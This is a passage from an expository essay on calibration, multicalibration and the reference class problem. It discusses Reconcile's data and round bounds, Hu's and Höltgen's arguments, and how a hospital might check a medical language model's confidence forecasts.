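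The disputed region has to be large because the hospital must measure the rate there. In general, suppose the estimates differ by more than *ε* on a share *α* of the cases. The larger group then has a share of at least *α*/2, and one model's average is off by at least *ε*/2, so correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least *αε*²/8. Roth and colleagues round the corrections, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to *αε*²/16. If the models start with Brier scores *B*₁ and *B*₂, the procedure, which they call Reconcile, takes at most

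16(*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*αε*²)

rounds. When it ends, the models differ by more than *ε* on less than a share *α* of the cases.

The hospital also needs data that neither team used to build its model. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number of cases grows as 1/(*α*³*ε*²), compared with 1/(*αε*²) for measuring the rate in a single class with share *α*. For a share of 5%, that is 400 times as many. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many features they use.

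Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and should end up within five points of each other on 95% of cases. They say this takes 800 rounds and at most 34,000 cases, but these figures leave out constant factors. With its constant included, the 2023 bound allows up to 25,600 rounds. For the same *α* and *ε*, the 2023 bound on the amount of data requires roughly a billion cases even to bring the disputed share below 10%. These are worst-case guarantees, and a hospital would probably need far less data. Still, the figure of 34,000 only illustrates how the requirement grows and can't be treated as a sufficient sample size.

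Agreement between models also doesn't make them right. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No record of past weather could distinguish the two, and forecasters who always gave 50% would agree in both. Similarly, two models that gave 90% to every answer from the assistant would agree, and Reconcile would never reveal the problem with rare interactions.

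Someone has to propose a better model or name a class in which the current one fails. Roth and colleagues therefore suggest "contestable" models, which come with a set of checked cases. Anyone may name a class, and if it is large enough and the average forecast there is too far from the observed rate, the forecast is corrected. Statistical safeguards allow the same checked cases to be reused for a very large number of challenges. With such a model, a company that quotes the assistant's overall 90% and a critic who quotes the 55% for rare interactions would no longer have to decide which class is the right one, because the company's forecast would have to match the rate in both. But the critic would need more than the 20 checked answers now in the record.

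Models with nearly equal forecasts can still lead to different decisions. Forecasts of 84% and 86%, for example, fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action for each individual.

### Many forecasts and the single case

Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many forecasts at once eases the reference class problem. Each forecast may depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of class, but two equally good models can't differ widely about many people, because their differences can be used to improve at least one of them. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single forecast.

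Roth and Tolbert's example of a single forecast concerns a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him with all spectators, with Scouts or with Canadians. But these particular numbers imply that he did pay. Only one person who wasn't a Scout paid, so at least one of the two Canadians who paid was a Scout, and that must be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether Alfred was one of them, which is what they intend.

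Roth and colleagues consider a similar objection on behalf of Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else is no comfort to him. Roth and colleagues reply that because few people are like Kasey, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours them. The user of the medical assistant could do the same with the 15 answers in both classes. Checking all of them would take 225 units of her time or money, a small amount when spread over 1,000 answers.

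This works well if the disputed cases are scattered, but they may all belong to one rare class. After reconciliation, the two models' average forecasts in a class with share *μ* can differ by up to *α*/*μ* + *ε*. With *α* at 5% and *ε* at five points, the limit is ten points over all medical answers and 30 in pharmacology. For rare interactions, which make up 2% of the answers, it is 255 points, which has no effect because forecasts can't differ by more than 100. The models could disagree about every answer on rare interactions, and a patient who takes unusual drugs could be in Kasey's position each time. Roth and Tolbert's result therefore gives more assurance to the hospital than to such a patient.

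Chang and colleagues go further by treating the reference class problem as equivalent to predictive multiplicity and proposing Reconcile as a solution to both, including for estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patient. They rely on Dawid's proof that two forecasters must eventually agree almost everywhere if both are calibrated on every selection of cases that a computer could make. But the proof concerns an infinite sequence of cases, and Roth and colleagues point out that two such forecasters may differ substantially on any finite set. A hospital has only a finite record, so Dawid's result doesn't give it a unique probability for its next patient.

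### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Several philosophers and legal scholars have argued that fairness requires calibration within groups. They say that if a court's risk scores are calibrated among both Black and white defendants, a given score "means the same thing" for both groups. Hu objects that every defendant belongs to many groups.

In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8, meaning a risk of 80%, to people in eight groups of equal size, defined by race, sex and age (20 or 35). The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of people within each race and each age group, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, has a risk of 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Calibration by race and age doesn't determine which of these risks her score represents.

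Adding sex to the list would lower the women's forecast to 67.5%, which is close to the 70% for Emily's own group. Hu accepts that a longer list may make forecasts more accurate. But a further fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change her probability again.

Hu also argues that the appeal to meaning helps only in an odd situation, where the judge knows that the calibrated groups include the right class for each defendant but has no method for finding that class. If she had a method, she would simply look up the class's rate. This argument is less convincing, because a judge could have good reason to think that the right class is some combination of race, age and sex without knowing which one. If the scores were calibrated for every combination, she could use a score without knowing which combination was right. With more features, however, most combinations would contain too few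 people to test the calibration.

Hu shows that calibration within a few groups can't establish what one person's score is evidence for, so it can't guarantee that the score treats that person fairly. The objection matters much less if a user wants to make fewer mistakes over many decisions, because then only the averages need to be right.

### Choosing classes by what is at stake

Benedikt Höltgen, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in certain sets will occur. On his view, a probability depends on which few features someone uses to describe the situation and which rule turns that description into a number, so it isn't a property of the event itself. He calls a set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur.

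Such forecasts are useful for decisions when they are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person deciding. In the first of the user's two corrected forecasts, the 800 answers outside pharmacology have probabilities above 85%, so she acts on them. The probabilities imply that about 60 of these answers will be wrong, and 60 were wrong in the record. She loses 100 units for each error, or 6,000 in total, and checking the 200 pharmacology answers takes another 3,000. She can predict the combined loss without knowing which answers are wrong, because she loses the same amount for each error. If she would lose 10,000 units for an error about a rare interaction, she would need forecasts that are also calibrated on rare interactions.

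Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a forecaster can choose one that should be calibrated on the sets she cares about. This gives her a practical reason to include some classes on the list and leave others off, which statistical relevance alone could not provide. But her aims may not determine the forecast for a single answer. The two orders of correction produced forecasts that were calibrated on the same large classes but differed by 15 points on a pharmacology answer with a source.

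Höltgen says that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Good calibration in the past still gives that person some reason to rely on the next forecast, and he suggests evaluating the policy behind a decision instead of the decision itself. His argument removes the problem for people who make many similar decisions, but it does little for a patient who has only one to make.

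He also doubts that correcting forecasts class by class achieves much more than predicting each class's average. That is fair for the user's example, in which she started with 90% for everything and ended with class averages. It is less fair if she starts with a detailed model, because shifting all the forecasts in a class by the same amount preserves the differences between them.

### Language models' confidence

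A language model's confidence in its answers can be accurate in one class and misleading in another. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight families of models in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the other languages. A hospital whose staff type some questions in Portuguese therefore has reason to put language on its list.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration directly. The method takes an initial score, for example from a second language model that judges the answers, and corrects it to match the observed rate in each class. The classes are groups of prompts and responses, such as all medical questions. If the score predicts hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, the corrected score should be right on average across those questions.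 According to the paper, multicalibration isn't the same as maximising accuracy, though the two are closely tied. If a class is defined by the response, the user can't place an answer in it until the model has answered. Such a class can still pass the observability test, because she can place the answer before she knows whether it is right.

The largest test so far, reported in *MCGrad* (2025), concerns other kinds of prediction and covers more than 120 models on a company's internal platform. Multicalibration improved log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident errors, for 88.7% of the models and reduced the average calibration error for 86.0%. According to *MCGrad*, earlier methods could make a model worse by overfitting, and the original algorithm's running time and memory use grow at least in proportion to the number of classes. A long list of classes may therefore need little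 extra data but much more computing.

### Which claims to check

A forecaster needs enough checked claims from every class on the list. To estimate the assistant's 55% rate for rare interactions to within five points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 380 checked answers. Rare interactions make up 2% of the record, so the hospital would have to check about 19,000 random answers to get that many. It could instead ask the assistant extra questions about rare interactions, as long as they are typical of the ones its doctors will ask. The hospital would then have to give those answers less weight when calculating rates for broader classes, or they would make the estimated rate for all medical answers too low.

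The checked claims must also come from the same population as the new ones. Höltgen shows that if forecasts are off by 20 points on average across a population, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 would show an error below five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A forecaster who draws her sample at random is therefore unlikely to be misled by her past calibration.

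A biased sample gives no such protection, however large it is. In the earlier example of selective checking, an assistant was right 90% of the time, but only 75% of its checked answers were right. The correction procedure would lower an accurate forecast of 90% to 75%, and the Brier score would appear to improve because it is calculated from the same biased record. Updating the assistant causes a similar problem, since the old answers may no longer represent the new ones. The hospital would then have to check new answers in every listed class to learn whether its forecasts still hold.
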